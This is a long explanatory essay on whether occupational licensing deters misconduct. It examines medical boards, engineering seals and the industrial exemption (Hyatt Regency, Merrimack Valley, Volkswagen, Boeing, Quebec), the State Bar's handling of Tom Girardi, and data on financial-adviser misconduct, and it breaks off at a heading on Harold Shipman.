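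Second chances are also easier to defend than LaPaglia's case suggests. Allensworth and Gallagher support them for doctors whose skills have slipped and can be retrained, and for those whose misconduct was caused by addiction or depression that responds to treatment. Removing such a doctor would deprive patients of a good physician and make them little safer. Allensworth and Gallagher would almost never give a third chance, and they would not give a second to someone who used the license to make money from drugs or to extort sex. But a doctor can be both addicted and dishonest, so a board has to work out whether treating the addiction would have prevented the crime. In LaPaglia's case, the forged signatures and cash sales should have made the board doubt that it would.

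### California's limits on reinstatement

According to the California Medical Association's *Governor signs CMA bill to protect patients*, a published report found that California's medical board had reinstated 10 of 17 doctors who asked for their licenses back after losing or surrendering them over sexual misconduct. A 2022 law, Assembly Bill 1636, then ended the board's discretion to reinstate doctors who had lost their licenses for sexual misconduct with a patient.

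In 2026, the legislature extended the ban with Senate Bill 849, which followed an investigation by the San Diego television station KGTV. An early version would have required the board to revoke licenses it had reinstated since 2020, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). KGTV's *Doctor sexual misconduct bill introduced after Team 10 exposes loophole* reports that the board estimated this would affect one doctor. Legislators later changed the bill at the board's request. It now bars the board from reinstating doctors who surrender their licenses while facing a formal board accusation of sexual misconduct with a patient.

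Under the earlier law, the ban applied to doctors who had surrendered their licenses because they had committed sexual misconduct. A doctor who surrendered a license before a hearing could later argue that the misconduct was never proved. The new law removes that advantage, but it also prevents an innocent doctor who surrenders a license to avoid an expensive fight from getting it back. The ban doesn't affect complaints that the board dismisses before it makes a formal accusation. It also applies only to sexual misconduct, so a California doctor who lost a license for selling prescriptions, as LaPaglia did, could still ask the board to reinstate it.

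## Does licensing engineers prevent unethical engineering?

Doctors who defraud patients usually keep the money, while engineers who act unethically are more often under pressure from an employer who wants to save time or money. The people at risk may be hotel guests or airline passengers who never hired an engineer. A license could help if it gave engineers a duty that outranked their employer's wishes. The American engineering license does this, but most American engineers don't hold one.

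### The license and the seal

According to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents, an applicant for an engineering license usually starts by earning a four-year degree from an accredited engineering program and passing an exam on the fundamentals. The applicant then works under a licensed engineer for four years, taking on increasing responsibility, before passing a second exam on professional practice. Those who complete these steps become professional engineers, or PEs. The details vary by state.

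A PE can seal engineering documents, and states generally require a seal for roads, bridges, dams and the structural design of buildings. The engineer who seals a project is personally answerable for the work and must have been in "responsible charge" of it, which means controlling the engineering decisions, including those made by subordinates.

PEs must also follow a code of ethics that requires them to hold public safety, health and welfare paramount and to accept only work they are competent to do. "Paramount" means that an engineer may not compromise safety to meet a deadline.

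### The industrial exemption

State laws excuse many engineers from all of this. Under an industrial exemption, engineers employed by a company can work on its products or facilities without a personal license. Some states' exemptions cover manufacturers, and others also cover public utilities. NSPE's *After Tragedy, Calls End License Exemption* counts 53 states and territories that allow exemptions in some form. (NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers, represents licensed engineers.)

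Design World, a trade magazine, says that the great majority of practicing engineers in the United States are unlicensed. The best estimate is that about one in five has a license. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figure of 19.1 percent for architecture and engineering in 2025 is consistent with that, but it is only a rough guide because it includes architects, who generally need a license, and technicians, who generally don't. Licenses are much more common among civil engineers than among people who design cars or electronics.

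NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for an end to the exemptions. It argues that someone in the chain of decisions should have "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations", and that exempt engineers don't have the same legal and ethical obligations as licensed ones. NSPE's members would probably get more work if more designs needed a seal, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. NSPE concedes that licensing every engineer wouldn't prevent every disaster, and that unlicensed engineers are not necessarily incompetent.

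The main argument for the exemption is that other safeguards already cover manufactured products. A car has to meet federal standards, and its maker can be sued if it injures someone. Thousands of people may work on one airplane, so no single engineer can check all of it. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, has also defended the exemption on practical grounds, but said in *Industrial Exemption* (2014) that it would reconsider if nearly all state boards made licenses easier to use across state lines and if any change protected the jobs of engineers already in charge of projects.

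### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On July 17, 1981, two walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The structural engineers were licensed, and their drawings carried a seal. *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), a Missouri Court of Appeals decision, describes what went wrong.

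The original design hung a second-floor walkway and a fourth-floor walkway from the same six steel rods, which ran from the atrium roof down through both. Each walkway's connections to the rods had to support only that walkway. The steel fabricator found this hard to build and proposed two sets of rods, one to hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof and another to hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor walkway. The fourth-floor connections then had to carry both walkways, twice the original load.

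Daniel Duncan, the project engineer, approved the change without the calculations needed to show it was safe. When a technician questioned it, Duncan said the new arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept." He also assured an architect it was sound. Even the connections in the original drawings had not met the city's building code. Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had allowed his seal on the drawings without reviewing the critical drawing or making sure someone else had.

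The engineers had another chance to find the error. After part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction because of poor workmanship, the owner paid the firm extra to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The engineers checked only the roof steel, but told the architects they had found the suspended walkways satisfactory.

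The threat of losing a license deters only people who realize they are taking a risk. Duncan probably assumed the connection would hold, so he may not have weighed the few hours perhaps saved by skipping a calculation against the loss of his career. The false report on the atrium is harder to excuse, because both men knew what they had and hadn't checked, and they were dishonest even though they were licensed engineers with a great deal to lose.

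The license did make it harder for Gillum to avoid blame. By sealing the drawings, he had accepted responsibility for Duncan's work on them, so he couldn't defend himself by blaming an employee for the mistake. In January 1986, four and a half years after the collapse, the board's eight members voted unanimously to revoke both licenses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers in Skywalk Collapse Appeal for Return of Licenses*. The board also revoked the firm's certificate to provide engineering services in Missouri, and the appeals court upheld all three decisions in 1988.

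### The Merrimack Valley explosions

Massachusetts law didn't require a professional engineer's seal on plans for natural gas projects in the Merrimack Valley. On September 13, 2018, high-pressure gas entered a low-pressure network there and set off fires and explosions in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover. NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), an urgent report published two months later, recorded one death and 131 damaged buildings.

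A crew working for Columbia Gas had been replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Small pipes called sensing lines still connected the old main to the regulators that controlled the network's pressure. When the crew disconnected the old main, its pressure fell, and the regulators opened fully, as if the whole network were short of gas. The crew had followed its instructions, which didn't include moving the sensing lines first.

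The field engineer who wrote the plans had an engineering degree but not enough experience to take the second licensing exam. He had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensing lines, and he knew little about what would happen if the regulators lost their pressure signal. The department that maintained the regulators didn't take part in the company's review of the plans.

The NTSB concluded in its urgent report that a review by every department, together with a PE's seal, would probably have caught the omission. This is limited support for the seal, because the review might have been enough on its own. According to the NTSB's final report, two licensed engineers, one who supervised the field engineers and one who directed the department, had signed off on the project as part of their jobs. Neither had checked each step of the plans. They weren't in responsible charge of the project,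 and nobody had asked them to seal it.

A seal requirement would have given a PE a reason to read the plans closely, because the PE would have had to answer for them personally. It wouldn't have guaranteed a careful check, as the Hyatt drawings show. The NTSB's final report named weak engineering management as the probable cause. On seals, the NTSB formally found only that requiring one would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans.

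Massachusetts changed its law within four months of the explosions. The Massachusetts General Court's *Act Further Providing for the Safety of the Commonwealth's Natural Gas Infrastructure* (2018) requires a PE's stamp on gas companies' engineering plans when the work could pose a material risk to public safety. The act left the exemption in place for other industries. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *220 CMR* (2021) may do more to prevent a repeat, because it requires the engineer to understand the particular gas company's system well enough to review its plans effectively. A PE without that knowledge, such as one who had spent twenty years designing bridges, might also have missed the sensing lines.

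The NTSB asked every state that exempts gas projects from engineering license requirements to remove the exemption. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports the agency's complaint that all 50 states require a license to cut hair, but most let people design gas systems without one. The agency first counted 31 states with an exemption, then corrected the number to 34. NSPE has put the number of states that exempt public utilities at 16. That is also the NTSB's count of states without an exemption, so NSPE may have reversed the figures.

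Gas utilities objected. The APGA (2019), which represents publicly owned gas utilities, agreed that people with the right knowledge should approve construction drawings, but denied that a PE license was the only way to prove that knowledge. Other states have moved more slowly than Massachusetts. NSPE reported that Virginia's engineering board had drafted a change by early 2020. In Louisiana, a subcommittee was still studying the exemption more than five years after the NTSB's request, according to minutes from the state's engineering society (LES, 2025).

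### Volkswagen and Boeing

Unlike anyone at Columbia Gas, engineers at Volkswagen intended to break the rules. In 2006 they were designing a diesel engine for the American market and realized it could not meet the limit on nitrogen oxides and still appeal to buyers. They wrote software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. The company sold about 590,000 diesel cars with cheating software in the United States before regulators exposed the fraud in 2015.

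Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 guilty plea that some engineers had objected to the emissions cheating. In 2006 they took the matter to a senior manager, who decided to go ahead and told them, in substance, not to get caught. The work was done mostly in Germany, where the law protects the title of engineer but doesn't require a license for this kind of job. American states rarely require a license to write software either.

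If the United States had required a licensed engineer to certify each car's emissions system, Volkswagen would have needed at least one to sign a false statement, and the engineers who objected could have said that signing would cost them their licenses. But the people involved were already risking prison. A federal judge sentenced the engineer James Liang to 40 months in 2017, and the manager Oliver Schmidt later received seven years. The threat of prison didn't stop the scheme, so the threat of losing a license probably wouldn't have either, though it might have led a few more people to refuse.

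A license might have mattered more at Boeing. Two 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail during development, and many officials at the Federal Aviation Administration didn't learn of the change. If one engineer had been in responsible charge of MCAS and had needed to seal the final version, they would have had to consider what the more powerful system would do if a sensor failed.

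However, some Boeing employees already had something close to a license for this work. The FAA let them approve parts of the design on its behalf, and they were supposed to put FAA safety rules ahead of the company's schedule. One of them asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39 percent of respondents in this role said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. PEs employed by Boeing would probably have felt the same pressure.

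An engineering license also would not have covered everyone involved. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him.)

### Can a license help an engineer refuse?

NSPE's argument depends on engineers being able to say no to their employers. In principle, a seal requirement gives them some leverage, because an employer can't legally build without an engineer's seal. Refusing is also less awkward when the engineer can blame the licensing board instead of accusing the boss of dishonesty.

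One of the best-known refusals in American engineering didn't involve a license. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in their joints fail. Managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a vice president signed it instead. The shuttle broke apart shortly after takeoff, killing all seven people aboard. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told investigators what had happened, and restored him only after members of Congress protested.

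Thiokol got around McDonald's refusal by finding someone else to sign, and a company that needs a PE's seal can try the same thing. If each engineer has an even chance of refusing and only one can seal the plans, the project stops half the time. If five can, and they decide independently, all five will refuse only about 3 percent of the time. A refusal is therefore more likely to stop a project when few people can replace the engineer. The rule on responsible charge limits who can do so, because a PE who didn't supervise the work can't properly seal it. The Massachusetts rule on knowing a particular company's gas system also limits the pool.

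Dismissal is a more direct threat. In March 1972, the San Francisco area's new rail system, BART, fired three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train controls. That October, a control failure sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont and injured several people. The engineers sued and settled for some money three years later, which was poor compensation for losing their jobs.

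A license can help an engineer who sues after being fired for objecting to unethical work. Employers can fire most American employees for almost any reason, but many states make an exception when a dismissal violates public policy. In 1996, Colorado's supreme court heard the case of an accountant who said an insurer had fired her for objecting to its accounting practices, and ruled that an accounting board's ethics rules could be a source of such policy. A licensed engineer could make a similar argument from a state board's rules. An unlicensed engineer would have a harder time relying on the ethics code of a private society, which has no legal force of its own.

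These cases show how a license could help, but not how often it does. Famous whistleblowers are a poor sample, since few people hear about an engineer who quietly refused and got the design changed. A better test would compare licensed and unlicensed engineers in similar jobs under similar pressure. Until someone does that, the claim that a license gives engineers the power to refuse is plausible but largely untested.

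### Quebec

Licensed engineers in Quebec paid for contracts and tolerated dishonest practices for years, although the code of ethics of their self-regulating licensing body, the Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec, specifically forbids both. Some of these engineers ran the province's largest engineering firms. NSPE could fairly say that Volkswagen and Boeing show what happens without licensing, but Quebec is harder to explain that way.

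From 2011 to 2015, a public inquiry led by Justice France Charbonneau investigated corruption in construction. The Charbonneau Commission's *Rapport de la Commission d'enquête* describes collusion and corruption schemes that engineering firms and contractors organized in Montreal and elsewhere. Firms secretly shared out public contracts instead of competing for them, and illegally gave money to political parties. In Laval, a suburb of Montreal, the disciplinary council suspended the city's former engineering director for ten years. By then, Courrier Laval counted 11 engineers sanctioned over the city's scheme.

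The latest major decision is *Ingénieurs (Ordre professionnel des) c. Lamarre* (2025), in which the Conseil de discipline de l'Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec ruled on the conduct of Jacques Lamarre, the former president of SNC-Lavalin. The council found that he had paid or ordered, or must have known about, roughly C$2 million in benefits for Saadi Gaddafi, a son of Libya's ruler, during a stay in Canada in 2008. It also found him responsible for misconduct over illegal political donations in Quebec. The decision lists the penalties for executives of other firms.

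| Executive | Position | Decision | Fines | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Pierre Sauriol | President, Dessau | 2018 | C$50,000 | Given up permanently |
| Rosaire Sauriol | Executive vice president, Dessau | 2018 | C$100,000 | Given up permanently |
| Shoiry | Chief executive, Genivar | 2020 | C$75,000 | Given up permanently |
| Olechnowicz | President, Cima+ | 2021 | C$75,000 | Given up permanently |
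| Poulin | President, SM | 2021 | C$50,000 | Revoked |
| Jacques Lamarre | President, SNC-Lavalin | 2025 | C$75,000 | Revoked |

These look like severe penalties, since all six lost the right to practice. But Lamarre had joined the profession in 1966 and had been registered as a retired engineer since 2018. He resigned from the order four months before it revoked his license for acts committed between 2001 and 2009. Revocation cost him a title and some reputation, but almost no future income. His fines came to less than 4 percent of the amount spent on Gaddafi's visit. (He kept the right to appeal the finding of guilt.)

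Part of the problem was that few people were checking for misconduct. In the English version of its recommendations, the Charbonneau Commission (2023) reports that the provincial office supervising the professions noticed nothing wrong with the engineers' order before 2012–2013. The office counted the order's inspections but didn't examine their quality or whether inspectors looked for corruption. One engineer testified that the order had missed his firm's illegal billing for years because the billing fell outside the professional side of the business.

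The order also had no power over firms. It could discipline an engineer who paid a politician, but not the company whose culture encouraged the payment or an executive who wasn't an engineer. Missouri's board had been able to revoke the Hyatt firm's certificate as well as its engineers' licenses. The commission noted that 35 American states and nearly all the other Canadian provinces required engineering firms to have such authorization. It recommended that Quebec's professional orders oversee firms too, as British Columbia's later oversight law allows. It also recommended mandatory ethics training, but admitted that this was "not a panacea."

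The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec's *Collusion* announced seven disciplinary complaints linked to the inquiry's hearings and mentioned about a hundred other investigations into collusion or corruption. In a profession of roughly 60,000 people, that is less than 0.2 percent. Most Quebec engineers had nothing to do with the schemes, and licensing may have helped keep them honest. But the firms' leaders decided how to win contracts, and a young engineer who objected would have been objecting to licensed engineers.

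On July 6, 2016, the provincial government put the order under trusteeship. Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 689-2016* (2016) says that persistent problems of governance, internal management and funding had left it unable to protect the public or control how its members practiced. The decree cites an earlier report that found the order's leaders disagreed about how to protect the public and how much to spend on it, but it doesn't accuse them of corruption. Three appointed administrators (a lawyer, an engineer and an accountant) gained the power to approve or block the board's resolutions. The trusteeship ended in February 2019, when Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 50-2019* (2019) declared that it was no longer justified.

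### Oregon's traffic-light case

While Quebec's order had missed corruption among its own members, Oregon's engineering board spent about two years investigating Mats Järlström, who had an electrical engineering degree from Sweden but no Oregon license. Järlström became interested in traffic lights after a red-light camera caught his wife's car in 2013. He concluded that the standard formula for yellow lights was flawed because it didn't allow for drivers who slow down to turn. He sent his analysis to officials, journalists and the board, and described himself as an engineer.

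The board fined Järlström $500 for practicing engineering without a license and for calling himself an engineer. He had not designed a traffic light or offered to work for anyone. He sued with help from the Institute for Justice, and the board conceded that it had violated his right to free speech. In December 2018, a federal judge struck down the state's restriction on the word "engineer" because it covered so much harmless speech. In 2020, the Institute of Transportation Engineers changed its recommended method to allow for turning drivers, much as he had proposed.

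Boards have good reason to pursue some unlicensed people. Someone who forges a seal on the plans for an apartment building could kill its residents. But Järlström's calculations could affect a traffic light only if an official agreed with them. His case also wasn't a single lapse, since the board had previously investigated a candidate for governor who called himself an engineer in a political advertisement. These cases don't prove that the board neglected misconduct by licensed engineers, but they fit the complaint in Econlib that boards are often more eager to pursue outsiders than their own members.

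## How well are lawyers, accountants, financial advisers and trades policed?

Cynthia Krom examined 14,900 disciplinary actions against lawyers, physicians and certified public accountants (CPAs) in four states from 2008 to 2014. Licensing boards disciplined lawyers and physicians at a rate at least seven times that of CPAs. Penalties were inconsistent between states and even within them. Allensworth and Gallagher, citing Krom's study, note that lawyers often received harsher punishment than physicians or CPAs for misconduct in their work.

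Lawyers could be disciplined more often than accountants simply because more of their misconduct is reported. Suppose each profession has 10,000 members and 500 of them commit misconduct in a year. If 14 percent of the lawyers' misconduct and 2 percent of the accountants' is reported to a board, and half of the people reported are disciplined, then 35 lawyers and 5 accountants will be disciplined, a sevenfold difference even though misconduct is equally common in both professions.

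Accountants' misconduct may well be less likely to reach a state board. Many CPAs work inside companies and have no outside clients to complain about them. The people who rely on an audit are mostly investors, but the auditor's client is the company, and a company that wants flattering accounts has no reason to complain about a lenient auditor. Federal regulators also handle some of the largest cases, including the cheating on ethics exams at Ernst & Young. Accountants could still be more honest than lawyers, but disciplinary rates can't show whether they are.

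Nearly 14 percent of the sanctions in Krom's study were for what she called "social crimes", such as unpaid child support or student loans, drunk driving and general unprofessional conduct. Boards can easily detect most of these because a court, the police or a loan agency already has the evidence. Federal law requires states to have a procedure for suspending the licenses of parents who owe child support. Such a suspension may help collect a debt, but it is very weak evidence of how someone treats clients. Krom argued that some of these penalties may be unconstitutional.

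### Tom Girardi

Lawyers' clients complain often, but their complaints don't always lead to action. Tom Girardi was a prominent Los Angeles lawyer who represented injured people. When such a client wins a settlement, the money usually goes first into a client trust account, which the lawyer controls but may not use for anything else. Girardi stole from these accounts. According to the IRS's *Former plaintiffs' lawyer Tom Girardi sentenced to more than 7 years* (2025), he ran his firm, Girardi Keese, like a Ponzi scheme from 2010 to 2020, using new settlements to pay clients he had already stolen from. When people asked for their money, he told them he first needed a judge's authorization or had to deal with a tax problem. More than $25 million of the firm's money went to a company his wife had set up for her entertainment career.

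The State Bar of California licenses and disciplines the state's lawyers, but the state supreme court makes the final decision to suspend or disbar them. The State Bar's *Open Letter Regarding the State Bar's Thomas V. Girardi Disclosure* (2022) lists 205 disciplinary matters about Girardi, a lawyer, over 40 years. About 120 of them involved client trust accounts.

| How the State Bar closed the matter | Matters |
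|---|---|
| At intake, without an investigation | 60 |
| After an investigation | 61 |
| While preparing charges | 4 |
| Privately, for example with a warning letter | 13 |
| By disbarring Girardi | 3 |
| Because he had already been disbarred | 64 |

The State Bar's earliest matter involving Girardi dates from August 1982. A 1989 file covers eleven lawsuits and claims, nine of them naming Girardi or his firm, and the State Bar closed it for insufficient evidence. On one day in August 1992, the State Bar privately closed six matters, two of which alleged that Girardi had misappropriated money. Anyone who checked his license before the court disbarred him in June 2022 would have found no public discipline.

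Some of the complaints were probably weak, since a lawyer with thousands of clients will disappoint a few of them. Another 69 arrived only after a December 2020 petition to force his firm into bankruptcy, but the other 136 came earlier. According to the ABA Journal, a lawsuit finally ended his career by accusing him of keeping money meant for families of people killed on Lion Air Flight 610, the first of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A federal jury convicted him of wire fraud in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

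### What the State Bar's reviews found

In 2021, the State Bar paid an outside lawyer, Alyse Lazar, about $25,000 to read 115 of the closed files. The State Bar of California's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) reports that she found errors in staff's handling of the cases, but no sign in the files that Girardi had influenced anyone. This is weak evidence that he hadn't, because people who accept favors rarely record them in case files. The State Bar then spent about $1.2 million on a second review. Its investigators could subpoena documents, and they interviewed 74 witnesses.

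The second review, Halpern May Ybarra Gelberg's *Independent Investigation for the State Bar of California* (2023), concluded that Girardi's connections had more likely than not affected the handling of complaints. One employee in the prosecutors' office, together with his wife and their business, received more than $600,000 from Girardi's firm while he worked for the State Bar. The investigators found no evidence that he decided any cases against Girardi, but two of his colleagues did, a prosecutor who attended Girardi's parties and an investigator whose daughter had worked at the firm. An executive director also fired two senior attorneys while they were pressing for serious charges.

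Staff with conflicts of interest closed eight of the cases. There may have been more such cases, because records were missing and memories had faded, but personal ties probably don't explain why more than a hundred other complaints led to no action.

The California State Auditor's *The State Bar of California's Attorney Discipline Process* (2022) suggests that pressure to reduce a backlog weakened discipline, because State Bar staff concentrated on closing cases quickly. Of more than 221,000 cases closed between 2010 and November 2021, about 5 percent ended in public discipline and 10 percent in private measures. One lawyer drew 165 complaints in seven years but was not disciplined and still had an active license. Another drew 87 complaints over 20 years, and the State Bar sought disbarment only after a federal court had convicted the lawyer of laundering money through client trust accounts.

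Staff also tended to close a case when the client withdrew the complaint. The auditor reviewed 33 cases in which the client had lost interest or settled with the lawyer, and found evidence of misconduct in seven. Separately, clients of one lawyer kept complaining that they hadn't received their settlements, and the State Bar generally closed each case once the lawyer paid. It received more than ten complaints over two years before deciding to examine the lawyer's bank records, and then took another six months to do so. The records showed that nearly $41,000 of clients' money was missing.

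A system that relies on complaints is bad at catching this kind of theft. The lawyer can take money from a quiet client to pay one who complains, and that client then has no reason to pursue the matter. A board that considers each complaint separately sees what looks like a series of late payments. Girardi's scheme worked the same way on a much larger scale.

### California's trust account reviews

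Since 2022, State Bar staff can no longer close a case just because the client withdraws the complaint. Staff also check new complaints against a lawyer's earlier ones, and they must investigate even a small overdraft if the lawyer has had a related complaint in the past two years. Lawyers must now report some kinds of misconduct by other lawyers, as the State Bar of California's *Attorney Misconduct Complaint* form mentions. Colleagues could be valuable witnesses in a case like Girardi's. Law360's *Ex-Girardi Atty Hid Firm's Diversion Of Funds, State Bar Says* describes the disciplinary trial of a former lawyer at his firm, whom the State Bar accuses of concealing the theft of millions from one family's settlement. The lawyer argues that the State Bar is blaming him for what Girardi did.

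The most promising change is a check on lawyers' trust accounts that doesn't depend on complaints. California lawyers must now report these accounts every year, and accountants review the records of a random sample. The State Bar of California reviewed 100 lawyers in 2025 and selected another 400 in 2026. It has often found poor record-keeping, both at large firms and among lawyers who work alone.

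Banks already had to tell the State Bar when a trust account had insufficient funds. These notices fell 47 percent, from 1,402 in fiscal year 2023 to 738 in 2025, which the State Bar attributes largely to training and the new reporting rules. The drop probably means that lawyers are being more careful, but a lawyer who steals client money and keeps replacing it with new settlements may never overdraw the account. An accountant who compares the bank balance with what the lawyer owes each client is more likely to notice the theft.

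However, 400 reviews a year reach only about one in 500 of California's more than 200,000 active lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Launches Random Audits of Client Trust Accounts* (2025) puts the cost of a review at $5,000 to $10,000, or $2 million to $4 million for 400. That is modest compared with the $14 billion that California lawyers hold for clients. Random selection is the right way to find out how common bad record-keeping is, but the State Bar would probably catch more thieves if it also reviewed lawyers who hold a lot of client money or have several similar complaints against them.

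Licensing also gives some victims a way to recover their money. The Times of San Diego (2026) reports that Kelly Duford Williams, a lawyer, spent the $65,400 a client should have received from a settlement for mold damage. A fund that California lawyers pay for covered that loss and paid more than $365,000 in all to 13 of Williams's victims.

### Financial advisers

People who sell securities in the United States have to pass exams and register with FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory organization. The industry calls this registration, but it is a license in the sense used here. FINRA publishes each adviser's history on its BrokerCheck website, including customer disputes, criminal cases, action by regulators and firings after allegations.

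Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used these records to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. They counted as misconduct only entries that most clearly indicate wrongdoing, such as customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, and left out pending and rejected complaints. On this definition, 7.28 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct. The median settlement was $40,000.

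Between a quarter and a third of advisers with a misconduct record had offended more than once, which is more than chance can explain. About 0.6 percent of advisers receive a new misconduct entry each year, and those with a record worked for another 3.6 years on average after their first entry. If all advisers had the same risk, only about 2 percent of those with a record would have a second entry (1 − 0.994^3.6). Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, even compared with colleagues at the same firm in the same county and year.

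The higher risk lasted too long to be explained entirely by several clients complaining in different years about the same bad investment. The chance of another entry was 11 percent in the first year after an offense, about 4 percent in the fifth and 1.5 percent in the ninth. A settlement is not proof of guilt, but the pattern was similar when Egan and colleagues counted only clear dishonesty, such as fraud or unauthorized trading.

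Employers punish misconduct more than the number of repeat offenders might suggest. About half of advisers who commit misconduct leave their firm within a year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who lose their jobs find another in the industry within a year. So of every 100 advisers who commit misconduct, about 72 are still advising clients a year later, 50 at the same firm and 22 at a new one.

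Firms that hire advisers with misconduct records tend to pay less and to employ more people with such records. They are also less likely to fire anyone for new misconduct, which makes these firms attractive to advisers who intend to reoffend. At Oppenheimer & Co., more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Misconduct was more common at firms that serve ordinary households, and in counties with many elderly people and few graduates. Disciplined doctors similarly end up working in prisons and clinics for the poor.

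### What a public record adds

Most financial advisers with a record of misconduct are still licensed, so a client can't use the license to tell which of two advisers is the greater risk. The client can compare their records on BrokerCheck, a free website. Advisers with a record make up 7.28 percent of all advisers and are five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct, so they account for roughly a third of it. Clients could avoid much of this misconduct by checking BrokerCheck, which takes a few minutes.

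Few clients seem to check practitioners' records. Egan and colleagues suggest that many don't know the records exist or can't interpret them. The license itself may also discourage people from making a check that would protect them. In the excerpt from her book in The Practice, Allensworth writes that many consumers assume anyone legally allowed to practice must have a fairly clean history.

In other occupations, the public often has no disciplinary record to check. Tennessee lets people look up discipline against doctors and lawyers, but has no similar site for accountants, funeral directors or real estate agents. California's online register of lawyers showed public discipline, and Girardi had none. The State Bar agreed to release his complaint history only after the Los Angeles Times sued, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee.

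A good argument against publishing every complaint is that a malicious client could ruin an honest lawyer. BrokerCheck carries some of this risk for financial advisers. More than 12 percent of active advisers have an entry of some kind, but fewer than 8 percent have one that Egan and colleagues counted as misconduct. The rest may only have gone bankrupt or faced a complaint that failed. A register of lawyers could reduce this risk by showing only court judgments, settlements above a certain size and repeated private warnings. Even these entries might have alerted some of Girardi's clients.

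### Massage therapists and electricians

There is much less research on the trades. The best evidence comes from state audits of whether boards did what the law required, several of which Allensworth and Gallagher cite. In 2022, Arizona's auditor found that the massage therapy board had not investigated all the complaints it received, or had investigated them late, which increased the risk to the public. Massage clients are often undressed and alone with the therapist. A client who is assaulted doesn't need an expert to recognize what happened, but reporting it protects the next client only if the board acts on the complaint.

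In 2021, Louisiana's auditor told the state's massage board to get better at finding unlicensed and illicit businesses. An illegal massage business can be a front for serious crimes, so this isn't necessarily a misuse of the board's time, even though boards have an obvious interest in pursuing unlicensed competitors.

A 2021 audit in Massachusetts covered boards for several occupations, including electricians, massage therapists and veterinarians. The boards had failed to run criminal background checks on two-thirds of applicants, according to Allensworth and Gallagher, who cite the Boston Globe. One of the people licensed was an electrician on the sex offender register. Most of the unchecked applicants probably had no record, and a past conviction is a weak predictor of misconduct in general. But the state had decided that the checks were necessary, and customers who let an electrician into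 their homes might reasonably have believed that someone had done them.

Customers have less need to trust an electrician's wiring because most American cities and counties require a permit for major electrical work and send an inspector to look at the wiring before anyone covers it. They do this because customers can't see the wiring once the walls are closed, and a dangerous connection may work for years before it starts a fire. The inspector works for the local government and loses nothing by rejecting the work.

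Inspection can make even a dishonest electrician do safe work. Suppose an electrician could save $300 by using the wrong cable. If the only risk is a 2 percent chance that a licensing board finds out, the penalty must exceed $15,000 to deter this. If an inspector catches the fault 80 percent of the time, the penalty must exceed only $375, and redoing the job may cost more than that. Inspection therefore makes the license less important for preventing unsafe wiring. But it doesn't cover work done without a permit, and an inspector who approves the wiring has not checked whether the installer is safe to leave alone with a child.

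### When oversight catches misconduct

Most professional work would be hard to inspect in this way. A client who loses a lawsuit can't tell whether a better lawyer would have won, and finding out might require another lawyer to go through the whole case again. The same is true of a course of therapy or advice about a divorce.

But some parts of professional work are as easy to inspect as wiring. An accountant can check whether a trust account contains the clients' money without knowing anything about the lawyer's cases. The check also doesn't depend on a client being unhappy, so random reviews might catch a scheme like Girardi's when complaints did not.

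Inspectors have to be independent of the people they inspect. An audit is an inspection of a company's accounts, but the company pays for it and can usually hire a different firm next time. A building inspector who depended on electricians for work would probably fail fewer of them. Low rates of discipline among accountants are therefore least reassuring about auditors, whose clients may benefit from their misconduct.

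When nobody can inspect the work, a licensing board needs complaints from people who can recognize misconduct and can't be paid to stay quiet. Clients often drop a complaint once they are paid, but a bank that reports an overdraft on a lawyer's trust account has no claim to settle. Judges, hospitals and insurers also see many practitioners, so they can recognize conduct that a client might take for normal. Their reports are more useful when combined. BrokerCheck, for example, lists disputes from a financial adviser's previous firms that a single customer would not otherwise know about.

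Boards also tend to punish what is easiest to prove. For unpaid child support, another agency sends them a completed file, while proving a theft from a trust account may take months of work on bank records. That could explain why one lawyer can lose a license over child support while another keeps one despite 165 complaints.

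## Does discipline improve when the profession stops judging itself?

Doctors control nearly every American medical board, and the boards often let doctors who have abused their position keep practicing. The UK used to have a similar system. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses the country's doctors, dates from 1858, and for most of its history doctors ran it, wrote its rules and heard its disciplinary cases. A series of scandals ended that arrangement in the early 2000s. The results since then are some of the best evidence on whether outsiders judge professionals better than their colleagues do.

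### Harold Shipman

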